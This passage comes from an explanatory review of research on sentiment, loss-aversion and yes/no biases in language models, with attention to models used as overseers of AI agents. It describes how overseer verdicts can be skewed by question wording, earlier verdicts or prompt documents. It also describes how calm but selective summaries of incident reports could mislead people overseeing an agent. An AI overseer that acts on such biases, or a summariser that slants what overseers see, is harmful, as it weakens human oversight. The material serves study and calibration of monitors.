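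Anger fell much more than fear, which suggests that the browsers mostly changed the wording and left the alarming facts in place. Anger in a news article often comes from how the journalist writes, so plainer wording removes it. Fear can come from the event itself, and even a flat sentence about a school shooting is frightening. The summaries that became more negative did so mainly because they condensed the criticism and dropped the context that softened it.

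The audit's accuracy measure would not have caught that kind of omission. Xia and colleagues split the summaries into sentences and checked whether the article supported each one. On average, the articles supported 82.8% of the sentences. A summary containing only true sentences about the worst things in an article would score 100%.

### Interviews, reviews and essays

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, including positive texts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each original and each summary was positive, neutral or negative. In a check against customers' star ratings, it classified 92% of reviews correctly.

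The label changed for about a fifth of the summaries, almost always to or from neutral. For the interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1% of all summaries, depending on the model) and from neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%). Because these changes partly offset each other, every model produced only slightly fewer negative summaries than there were negative interviews.

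In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. It affected 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini, the weakest at preserving the tone of reviews. The models do tend to play down positive sentiment, as Alessa and colleagues conclude, but these are shares of all summaries, and people who review electronics are presumably pleased more often than not, so there was more positive sentiment to lose. When changes in every direction are counted, the losses are more even. With GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, the share of positive texts fell by 3.6 percentage points and the share of negative texts by 4.6. With Phi-3-mini, the positive share did fall much more than the negative share.

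One of their examples shows how hard such changes are to interpret. In a long review of a Samsung tablet, a customer calls it fun and useful and praises the apps and speed, but complains about the storage, battery and speakers. The customer is disappointed and is returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary briefly mentions the apps and customisation, then gives the faults and the return. The judge called the review neutral and the summary negative. The model cut more praise than criticism, but it kept the return, which is more informative to another buyer than the praise. It is debatable whether the summary is biased or just clearer than the review.

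Asking the model for balance made little difference. Alessa and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to be an unbiased summariser and preserve the original sentiment. With Llama-3-8B, the share of interviews whose label changed fell from 21.9% to 21.0%, while for reviews it rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. They also tried making negative words less likely as the model wrote. This reduced the share for reviews slightly, to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that drew heavily on the opening of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

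Models sometimes add emotional words to text they rewrite instead of toning it down. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' and models' revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them, and three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were given the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5% in most cases. The models' edits raised positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%.

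This result comes from editing rather than summarising, so it doesn't contradict the browser audit, but it does make it harder to believe that current models simply prefer neutral language. Whether they add or remove emotional words seems to depend on what the user asks for. Models remove emotional words when asked to shorten a text and add them when asked to improve an argument, with slightly more positive words added than negative ones.

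Counting emotional words reveals little about what an essay claims, as with the negative reviews full of positive words. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on a model were much more likely to write an essay that took no side. When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar of one of the students' essays, it garbled the argument. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready. In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, yet America was still not ready.

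### Why training might flatten summaries

Two papers from 2026 offer a cause for the calmer tone. Both concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training in which an automatic score, the reward, stands in for human raters. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score highly, developers subtract a penalty:

training objective = reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

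The reference model is a copy of the model from before this stage. The number β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model. Researchers usually call this the KL penalty because they measure the distance between the two models as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news. They scored the sentiment of each summary and measured the variance of the scores, which is low when the summaries have a similar tone whatever the originals were like. They report that reinforcement learning reduced this variance by 30% to 40%. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found those written after reinforcement learning more neutral. The paper gives the example of a model that would once have called a situation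 "deeply concerning" and now just states the facts.

Krasitskii and colleagues avoided one weakness of the browser audit by comparing two stages of the same model. A general tendency of summaries to drift towards the middle can't explain the difference between the stages. A related method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate scoring system, had a similar but weaker effect.

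In their other paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly the KL penalty pushed down positive words (−0.31), negative words (−0.34) and neutral words (−0.12). If these estimates are right, training suppressed positive words almost as much as negative ones. That would flatten the tone of summaries, which can make them sound less negative even if the model doesn't suppress bad news in particular.

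The evidence that training flattened the summaries is stronger than the explanation for it. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to the KL penalty, but that penalty pulls the trained model towards the reference model, whose summaries were more emotional, with a variance of 0.210. A stronger penalty should therefore bring the trained model's variance closer to 0.210. Instead, the variance fell from 0.184 at the weakest penalty to 0.121 at the middle one and 0.073 at the strongest. A scoring system that rewards measured language could explain why training flattened the summaries at all, but it doesn't explain this trend, because its influence should be greatest when the penalty is weak.

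Some evidence supports their explanation, since relaxing the penalty for emotional words alone raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. But their estimates of the penalty's contribution need careful reading. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* gives about 82%, and the other paper gives 62%. The 82% appears to be the negative part of the penalty's own influence, since the table lists the remaining 18% as positive. The 62% is more relevant because it is the penalty's share of all the suppression.

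### Calmer words, worse facts

Changes in models since January 2023 are unlikely to be the only reason the ChatGPT experiment and the browser audit differ. Some evidence does suggest that models have changed. When Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts repeatedly through Gemini 3.0 Flash, emotion faded, especially morally charged negative emotion. But GPT-3.5-turbo, a close relative of the early ChatGPT, already turned more interviews from negative to neutral than the other way round. Someone could settle the point with little effort by giving a current model the story of the girl flying to Australia.

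Post-training probably makes summaries less emotional, but it has a similar problem as an explanation, because OpenAI had already trained the early ChatGPT on human ratings and that version still kept more of the bad details. Developers may have done more of this training since, or done it differently. We can't tell from the experiments on Llama and Mistral, because they measured only how emotional the summaries were, not which events they mentioned.

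The kind of text must matter to some extent. Political news is full of anger that a summary can remove, while the story about the flight mostly lists events. Interviews and reviews also shifted in different ways when the same four models summarised them. A bias measured on one kind of text may not carry over to incident reports, because they have their own conventions about what belongs in a summary.

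The difference in what the researchers measured probably matters most. Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database, and an irritated engineer writes a report listing four failures and four successes of similar importance, with a lot of words like "appalling". A model summarises the report: "The migration duplicated 200 invoices, broke the search page and delayed payroll by three hours. All customer records transferred successfully."

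The classifier in the browser audit would probably label the report negative and the summary neutral, putting the case among the 34.8% in which negativity fell. By Acerbi and Stubbersfield's method, the model kept three of the four failures and one of the four successes, a difference of 0.5 in the proportion kept. That is more than four times the difference they found for ChatGPT. Both measurements would be correct. The article-by-article accuracy check would find no errors, because every statement in the summary is true.

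A manager who read only the summary would think the migration had gone worse than it did. The even wording might make this harder to notice, because readers can discount a report that sounds angry, but a calm list of failures looks complete. In experiments by Ghafouri and Ferrara, people rated texts that had passed through a chain of models as more credible, although they remembered fewer of the facts. A calm but selective summary could therefore mislead an overseer more than an angry one that left nothing out.

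Flattening can also make a problem seem less serious than it is. If the engineer had called the payroll delay "deeply concerning" because it exposed a flaw that could stop payments altogether, a summary that mentioned only a three-hour delay would leave out the main danger. A model can therefore overrepresent failures while understating how serious each one is.

None of these studies counted good and bad facts in a large number of summaries by current models, so it is still unclear whether such models select the worst facts. Researchers could test this by writing a few hundred reports with twelve facts each and preparing a good and a bad version of every fact, such as a bill that came in $2,000 under or over the estimate. In each copy of a report, they would choose at random which six facts are bad and shuffle the order. Every fact would then be good in about half the copies and bad in the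 rest, so neither its importance to the story nor its place in the text could explain why summaries kept one version more often than the other.

Researchers should count the good and bad facts that each summary keeps, and rate its tone separately. If models kept 60% of the bad versions and 45% of the good ones, that would be a 15-point bias in selection, even if the summaries sounded calm. The prompt should ask only for a shorter version, not for the main concerns. The paired facts should also be chosen carefully, because a payroll run that is three hours late can do more harm than an early one does good.

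## How models rate gains against losses

A model that fills its summaries with bad news may still judge sensibly how bad that news is when asked. Researchers usually test this with sums of money. When Marks and Vollberg asked models how it would feel to win or lose small sums, most models rated a win more strongly than an equal loss, which is the reverse of a negativity bias. When the same models chose between gambles, most gave gains and losses nearly equal weight. In tests that use good and bad traits instead of money, some models show a negative lean, but about half show almost none.

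### Two measures of how much a loss weighs

Psychologists describe how feelings depend on amounts of money with a value function:

strength of feeling = scale × amount^exponent

The scale is the rating for £1, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. The exponent sets how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. Suppose the scale is 10 and the exponent is 0.5. Winning £1 then rates 10, £4 rates 20 and £9 rates 30, so nine times the money produces only three times the feeling. With an exponent of 1, £9 would rate 90. Gains and losses can each have their own scale and exponent. If losses had a scale of 15 and the same exponent as gains, every loss would feel 1.5 times as strong as an equal gain. Rozin and Royzman call this negative potency.

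The other measure, λ (lambda), comes from choices. It is the number by which people in effect multiply a loss before comparing it with a gain, so a λ above 1 means loss aversion. Suppose a coin toss wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. The bet makes money on average, but someone with a λ of 2 treats the £10 loss as if it were £20 and refuses. Someone with a λ of 1 accepts. (Researchers usually estimate exponents for choices as well, which this example leaves out.)

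The classic human estimates, a λ of about 2.25 and an exponent of about 0.88, come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as its benchmark. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) compares three newer meta-analyses that put λ lower, at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The lowest figure is from a reanalysis that Yechiam co-wrote, which covers only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. A model with a λ near 1 is therefore less loss-averse than the 1992 benchmark, but perhaps no less loss-averse than real people.

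### Ratings of small wins and losses

Marks and Vollberg tested nine post-trained models and one base model. For the ratings, they asked each model to imagine a random choice between two shapes, which gave it a 50% chance of winning a stated sum and otherwise paid nothing. The model had to rate how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Other prompts replaced the win with a loss. The task used 20 amounts from £0.20 to £12, and each post-trained model completed it 30 times.

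The table shows the results when every amount had its own prompt, along with each model's λ from a separate set of choices.

| Model | Scale, gains | Scale, losses | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | λ in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 17.2 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 13.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
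| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9 | 29.8 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 nano | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.03 |

Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. The gap was widest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses at only about −25. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that.

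The exponents are all very low, from 0.01 to 0.37, so the models' ratings changed little as the sums grew. GPT-4o mini's curve gives about 46 out of 50 for winning 20p, which leaves little room for larger wins to score higher. The scale's limit of 50 could explain some of this flattening, but it can't easily explain why gains scored higher than losses, because the scale is the same length in both directions.

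The amounts were also tiny, at no more than £12. In four of the models, ratings of losses grew noticeably faster with the amount than ratings of gains did, so the advantage of gains shrank. If the fitted curves continued beyond £12, losses would be rated more strongly than gains above roughly £30 for Grok 4.3 and £40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the real ratings might not follow the curves that far. Marks and Vollberg point out that people also sometimes rate gains more strongly than losses when the sums are small, so a test with £12 at stake may reveal little about how models would rate a loss of £12,000.

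### Ratings made side by side

Marks and Vollberg also gave two of the models more to compare. In one version, the prompt included the model's earlier answers. In another, the model rated all 40 wins and losses in a single list.

| Model and method | Scale, gains | Scale, losses | Exponents (gains, losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, one at a time | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.20, 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier answers in view | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.56, 0.53 |
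| Kimi K2.5, jointly | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, one at a time | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.16, 0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier answers in view | 20.8 | 16.2 | 0.34, 0.45 |
| GPT-5 nano, jointly | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.98, 0.98 |

When the models rated the amounts together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The scales fell because £1 must get a low rating if £12 is to get a much higher one. In these joint ratings, GPT-5 nano treated gains and losses alike, while Kimi K2.5 rated a £1 loss over a quarter more strongly than a £1 gain. In a second study, with stocks that rose or fell by up to 12%, both models again rated gains more strongly than losses when they rated each change alone. The difference became too small to detect when they rated the changes together.

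The joint ratings may reflect less deliberation than they appear to. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amount as the rating, so winning £12 scored 12 and losing £12 scored −12. Copying the amount produces an even scale without any weighing of good against bad. The model could not do this for a deleted file or a leaked password, which have no amount to copy.

### Choices between gambles

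In the choice task, the models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, but both extremes came from models whose choices are hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini took more than half the gambles that were worse on average than the sure option, and none of the theories that Marks and Vollberg tried fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. For the other seven models, λ lay between 1.03 and 1.19.

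Most of those seven models seem to have been calculating averages. Five of them took at least 94% of the gambles that were better on average than the sure option and at most 10% of those that were worse. When a gamble and the sure option had the same average, most models chose the sure option. Breaking ties this way does not lower the average payoff, and it is different from treating every loss as twice its size.

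A choice always involves a comparison, and comparison had already weakened or reversed the preference for gains in the ratings. The difference between ratings and choices therefore does not necessarily show that models feel one way and choose another. Still, knowing a model's own ratings did not reliably help Marks and Vollberg predict its choices, so an overseer model's severity score may not predict what action the model would recommend.

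Other recent work also finds little consistent loss aversion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 reasoning models under neutral conditions. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), some models weighed losses more heavily, others weighed gains more heavily, and some made choices that did not fit this kind of value function.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, seem to contradict this. They tested 20 models released in 2024 for 30 biases, and the average score for loss aversion was 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.62, although Yechiam and Tarabeih put its λ at 1.09. The test's design probably explains the difference. The model chooses between a sure gain and a coin toss that either pays more than twice that gain or loses the same amount. For example, the choice could be between a sure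 $100 and a toss that wins $250 or loses $100. The toss is worth $75 on average, so a model with no loss aversion should take the $100. The toss is worth more than the sure gain only when the prize is more than three times that gain. A high score may therefore reflect correct arithmetic or a general aversion to risk.

### How easily the weight of a loss changes

λ also depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of a meta-analysis that reported strong loss aversion in people, and its λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79. After an abstract that reported almost none, it was 1.04. Qwen 2.5 moved in the same direction but much less, with values of 1.17 and 1.05.

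The instructions weaken this result because they told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model could reasonably have taken its task to be predicting what the people in the study would do. In another experiment, without that instruction, Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or keen on gains, then asked the models for their own choices. Qwen's λ was 1.74 when the people were described as loss-averse and about 0.94 when they were described as keen on gains. GPT-4o's was about 1.24 and 1.07, respectively. The size of the invented study, 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

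This matters for oversight because an overseer's prompt rarely contains only a log. It may also include a safety policy or reports of past incidents, written by people whose job is to worry about losses. If models copy attitudes this readily, those documents could make an overseer more averse to losses. The organisation might want that, but the extra aversion would come from the prompt rather than from training.

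### The base model

Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, weighted gains more heavily than losses, the opposite of what the inheritance argument predicts. Its scale was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses, and its fitted ratings were about 41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. If the result holds up, pretraining gave this model a bias toward gains, at least in how it talks about small sums of money.

Marks and Vollberg call the finding preliminary, with good reason. The provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so they had to use data from an earlier round, and nobody can collect more. The prompt in that round did not mention the 50% chance of winning. Only 62% of the 60 runs showed a larger scale for gains. The model also sometimes repeated the amount in the question, although the gap remained when those answers were removed, at about 43 against −33.

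Another problem is that the experiment did not include the post-trained version of the same model. The most similar model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, was the only post-trained model that did not clearly favour gains. Post-training may have reduced the preference in the Llama family, or the smaller model may never have had it. Only the paired comparison of base and post-trained models described earlier could show which explanation is right.

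The result still weakens the inheritance argument somewhat. Models might learn one slant for money and another for accidents and crimes because people write about these subjects differently. But a defender who offers this explanation gives up the simpler claim that models absorb a general human tendency to weigh bad more heavily than good.

### From money to harm

An overseer has to judge harm to other people, and a model's ratings of its own imaginary winnings may not be evidence of how it does that. A model has no use for £12, so its answer presumably reflects how people write about winning and losing, along with whatever post-training taught it about describing its own feelings, which may well include sounding cheerful. Marks and Vollberg asked about the model's own feelings to match earlier studies of people, and they suggest testing whether the ratings change when a model reports a user's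 feelings instead.

Most harms also lack an exact opposite. A £10 loss and a £10 win involve the same amount, but deleting 10,000 customer records has no equally good counterpart. An overseer could rate money evenly and still exaggerate the harm recorded in a log. The money experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against a negativity bias that affects everything a model judges, but weak evidence about severity ratings. The low exponents may matter more for oversight than the preference for gains, because severity scores given one at a time could bunch together in the same way.

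An older experiment suggests that it can matter whose actions the model is judging. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early Claude model, version 1.3, play simulated slot machines. The prompt listed the results so far, and the model picked the next machine. They then fitted a standard learning rule to its choices:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

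The model's estimated learning rate was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. If the expected payout from a machine is 25 cents, a payout of 50 cents would raise that expectation to about 47 cents, but a payout of nothing would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

The next experiment suggests that the model learns most from evidence that it chose well, rather than being optimistic in general. When the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones, the reverse of the pattern for the machine it chose. When the prompt described "someone else" as the player, the model learned equally from good and bad results.

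People behave similarly in comparable experiments, though their optimism is weaker. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such games. These networks developed the same asymmetries, so the habit may not be a mistake.

An overseer that watches another agent is in a similar position to the model reading about someone else's bets, so this experiment gives no reason to expect a bias in either direction. An overseer that reviews its own earlier verdict might be slower to accept evidence that it was wrong, whether it had flagged the case or passed it. One early model playing slot machines is weak evidence for either conclusion, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with current models and agent logs.

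### Good traits against bad ones

Malberg and colleagues' test for negativity bias is closer to an overseer's task. In a business setting, they describe something with three good and three bad features and ask the model which group carries more weight. They then give it a second version with every feature turned into its opposite.

Suppose a model assesses two suppliers. The first is honest, punctual and cheap, but rude, disorganised and hard to reach. The second is dishonest, late and expensive, but polite, organised and easy to reach. A model that gives the most weight to honesty, punctuality and price will weigh the good traits more heavily for the first supplier and the bad traits more heavily for the second. That is not negativity bias, because the same features decided both answers. A model with a negativity bias gives more weight to the bad traits of both suppliers.

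The average score was 0.12, which is a slight lean towards the negative, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Negativity score |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.02 |
| Mistral Small | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.48 |

Half of the 20 models scored within 0.1 of zero. The highest scores mostly belong to small or older models, though Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was neither small nor old in 2024, also scored high. Llama 3.2 1B's score of −0.48 means little because the model failed to pick an answer in a third of all the tests. Among the three Llama 3.1 models, scores moved closer to zero as size increased, from 0.47 to 0.14 to 0.03. This would be encouraging if the pattern held for other families.

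Even the high scores may reflect sound reasoning rather than bias. If lies are more informative than true statements, as Skowronski and Carlston argued, a buyer has good reason to give "dishonest" more weight than "honest". To rule this out, researchers would need to test features with measurable opposites, such as delivery two days early or two days late.

Earlier verdicts can also affect how a model judges new evidence. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, online comments and meals, with questions such as "Is this code production-ready?" Before the test item, the model saw a conversation with 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, either 90% "yes" or 90% "no". This history shifted the next verdict toward the majority answer by about five percentage points on average. The shift was 1.52 times as large after a mostly negative history as after a mostly positive one. It was also about twice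 as large on items the model was unsure about. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50.

Some of this pull could be reasonable, since a reviewer who has just seen nine bad submissions out of ten might expect the next to be bad. The difference between negative and positive histories is harder to justify. But in all three tasks, "no" was also the unfavourable answer, so the models may have been drawn to the word itself rather than the bad verdict. Temkit tried to separate the two and found signs of both, but had too few items to tell which mattered more in any given model.

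Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item. That removes the influence of past verdicts, but also the comparisons that made the money ratings more proportional. An overseer could perhaps keep the comparisons without that influence by including the same few reference cases, good and bad, in each new conversation, with scores that people had agreed on in advance.

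## Why models answer "no" more often than "yes"

Temkit could not fully separate a pull towards bad verdicts from a pull towards the word "no", but changing the question can. Suppose an overseer model answers "no" whatever the log contains:

| | "Is this log safe?" | "Is this log dangerous?" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless log | "No" is a false alarm | "No" is correct |
| Log with a real problem | "No" is correct | "No" is a miss |

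A bias toward "no" makes an overseer too harsh or too lenient depending on how the question is worded. Knowing that a model has this bias is therefore not enough to predict whether it will flag too much or too little.

The reversed-question check described earlier, which asks both questions about the same logs, also measures how strongly a model leans towards "no". A consistent model's two shares of "no" add up to 100%, because a log that gets "no" to one question should get "yes" to the other. Suppose the overseer answers "no" to the safety question for 30% of logs and "no" to the danger question for 90%. The total is 120%, so the model leans towards "no" by 10 points per question. Without that lean, it would call about 20% of the logs dangerous, but the safety question alone would give 30% and the danger question alone 10%. In practice, it works better to ask "Is this log free of problems?"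 and "Does this log show a problem?", because those two questions are exact opposites.

### Too cautious to say "yes"

*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the pattern, turned ordinary test questions into yes-or-no questions by adding a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" Most models were usually right when they answered "yes" (high precision), but they often failed to say "yes" when they should have (low recall). On questions that require combining several facts, 85% of Mistral 7B's "yes" answers were right, but it accepted only 42% of the correct proposed answers.

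On school maths problems, Mistral accepted 16% of the correct answers and, judging by its precision and accuracy, about 15% of the wrong ones, so it mostly said "no" whether or not the answer was correct. Gemma 7B mostly said "yes" on the same problems. It accepted 84% of the correct answers, but only 55% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, components that control how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. The prompt told the model to answer "Yes or No", so they measured how much attention each head paid to those two words:

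negative attention score = (attention to "Yes" + attention to "No") × log(attention to "No" ÷ attention to "Yes")

They add this up over every position after the instruction. If a head gives "No" a weight of 0.3 and "Yes" a weight of 0.1 at some position, that position contributes 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44. Swapping the weights gives −0.44, and a head that gives both words almost no weight scores close to zero.

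Models with a higher total score on a question were more confident in answering "no", with correlations from 0.36 to 0.63. The 100 highest-scoring attention heads overlapped by 74% to 80% across three very different kinds of question, so these heads seem to react to the answer options and not to what the question is about.

Retraining some of these heads on questions whose answer was "yes" reduced the bias more than retraining random heads did. Mistral's accuracy on the multi-fact questions rose from 65% to 71%. But on the maths problems, it accepted 78% of the correct answers and roughly 76% of the wrong ones after retraining, so its default answer had mostly shifted from "no" to "yes".

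### A fallback when the model doesn't know

Song, Yu and Yoon, three members of the same group, then tested whether models prefer the word "no" or the negative judgement it expresses. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), they put each question to four models in two formats. The model answered "yes" or "no" in one format and chose between two written-out answers with the same meanings in the other. For each format, they took the model's accuracy on questions where the negative answer was right and subtracted its accuracy on questions where the positive answer was right. The bias score is half the difference between the two formats' results.

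For example, suppose a model that must answer "yes" or "no" scores 90% on the negative cases and 60% on the positive ones, a gap of 30 points. With written-out answers it scores 80% and 70%, a gap of 10. Its bias score is half the difference between the two gaps, which is 10 points, or 0.10. If the model's negative answers reflected what it had learned about the facts and not the answer format, it would give them equally often in both formats and score zero.

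Before this comparison, Song and colleagues sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had the wrong answer or didn't know. The bias was strongest when the model didn't know, with a positive score in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Larger models weren't always less biased, since GPT-4o was more biased than the far smaller Mistral 7B.

Letting models answer "unanswerable" usually reduced the bias toward "no". When Qwen 2.5 7B lacked the relevant knowledge, it switched 94% of its "no" answers to "unanswerable", compared with 30% to 46% of its "yes" answers. But it also switched 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions where it had seemed to have the knowledge, while GPT-4o switched only 7%. Supplying the relevant facts also reduced the bias, as did lettering the options, "(A) Yes (B) No", for every model except Mistral.

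Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered made the bias worse in most cases. This is a problem for oversight, because written reasoning is a common way to make an overseer more careful. The bias was also strongest when the models lacked the facts to answer a question, and an overseer reading an ambiguous log may be in the same position. Giving the overseer an option such as "the log does not show enough to tell" would at least let a person see which verdicts are guesses.

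### "No" to both sides of a dilemma

The clearest comparison with people comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. The dilemmas in the last comparison came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

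404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the effect with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. Changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

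The models also had an omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, which people share to a lesser degree. In dilemmas about helping others, the models chose the generous option about half the time when it required action and 99% of the time when it didn't. If an overseer answers "no" to "Should we stop this agent?", the answer may reflect what is in the log, a bias against action or a bias towards the word "no". Also asking "Should we let this agent continue?" would reveal a bias towards the word, but a model biased against action would favour letting the agent run in both answers.

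### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

Cheung and colleagues think the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models as chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes their comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Centaur's result suggests that the cause is what chatbot training rewards, not fine-tuning in general. But all three versions belong to one model family, and a base model that answers dilemmas more or less at random would also look unbiased.

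A broader comparison suggests the opposite. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested base and fine-tuned versions of Falcon, Gemma and Llama models on 6,600 factual yes-or-no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. All 12 models, including the base models, leaned towards "no", and fine-tuning generally reduced the lean. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, converted from the paper's bias measure, show how often it gave its more common answer. An unbiased model would score 50%.

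| Questions about | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70% | 66% |
| Short stories | 91% | 63% |
| Properties of things | 69% | 54% |
| Everyday situations | 81% | 62% |

The two findings may both be right. Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy on the short stories from 59% to 87%. If models answer "no" when they don't know, a more capable model will do so less often. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a model can't become more accurate on them, and the caution that chatbot training rewards may matter more. Fine-tuning would then reduce the bias on factual questions and increase it on moral ones. Reading a log involves both facts and caution, so neither experiment is enough to predict how fine-tuning affects an overseer. Fine-tuning can't be the only source of the bias if base models already have it.

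### What the reversed question misses

Newer models still have the bias, but it has become harder to detect. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials. Huang separately varied the words, by replacing them with neutral labels such as A and B; their order, by printing "yes" before or after "no"; and what a "yes" affirmed, by asking whether the model approved or opposed.

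Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had a gap of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, though Huang could not score all its replies. The model almost always supported a course of action when support required answering "no", and almost never when it required "yes". The word itself accounted for −0.70 of the gap, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the other −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for affirming or denying.

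GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed the reversed-question check, because its gap was only −0.08. With neutral labels, however, it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question, possibly because a tendency to agree and a tendency to choose the word "no" had cancelled out when the answers were "yes" and "no". Replacing those words with letters helped the models that Song and colleagues tested, but it could make this model's verdicts worse. The model might lean towards finding a problem when asked about problems, and towards finding none when asked about safety. Running the reversed pair with both letters and words would reveal both tendencies.

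The biases mostly disappeared when a model strongly favored one answer and were largest when it was nearly undecided. A biased overseer could therefore look unbiased when tested on easy logs, so a test should include plenty of borderline cases.

Reasoning helped more here than Song and colleagues found. It brought Sonnet 4.5's gap about 0.70 closer to zero and, at the highest setting tested, halved GPT-5.6-Luna's lean towards affirming. One reason may be that these models were trained specifically to reason, while the older models were only told to think first. However, models don't always reason when asked to, and at the low setting Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of trials.

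A later study, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026), tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, by 11 points on average, including Claude Sonnet 5, which had leaned slightly towards "yes" in the earlier dilemmas.

A correction measured on one set of questions may therefore fail on another. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this by subtracting each model's average preference for an answer. The correction worked well under the conditions where they had measured it, but kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format. An organisation would have to measure its overseer's bias with the model, prompt and kind of log it uses.

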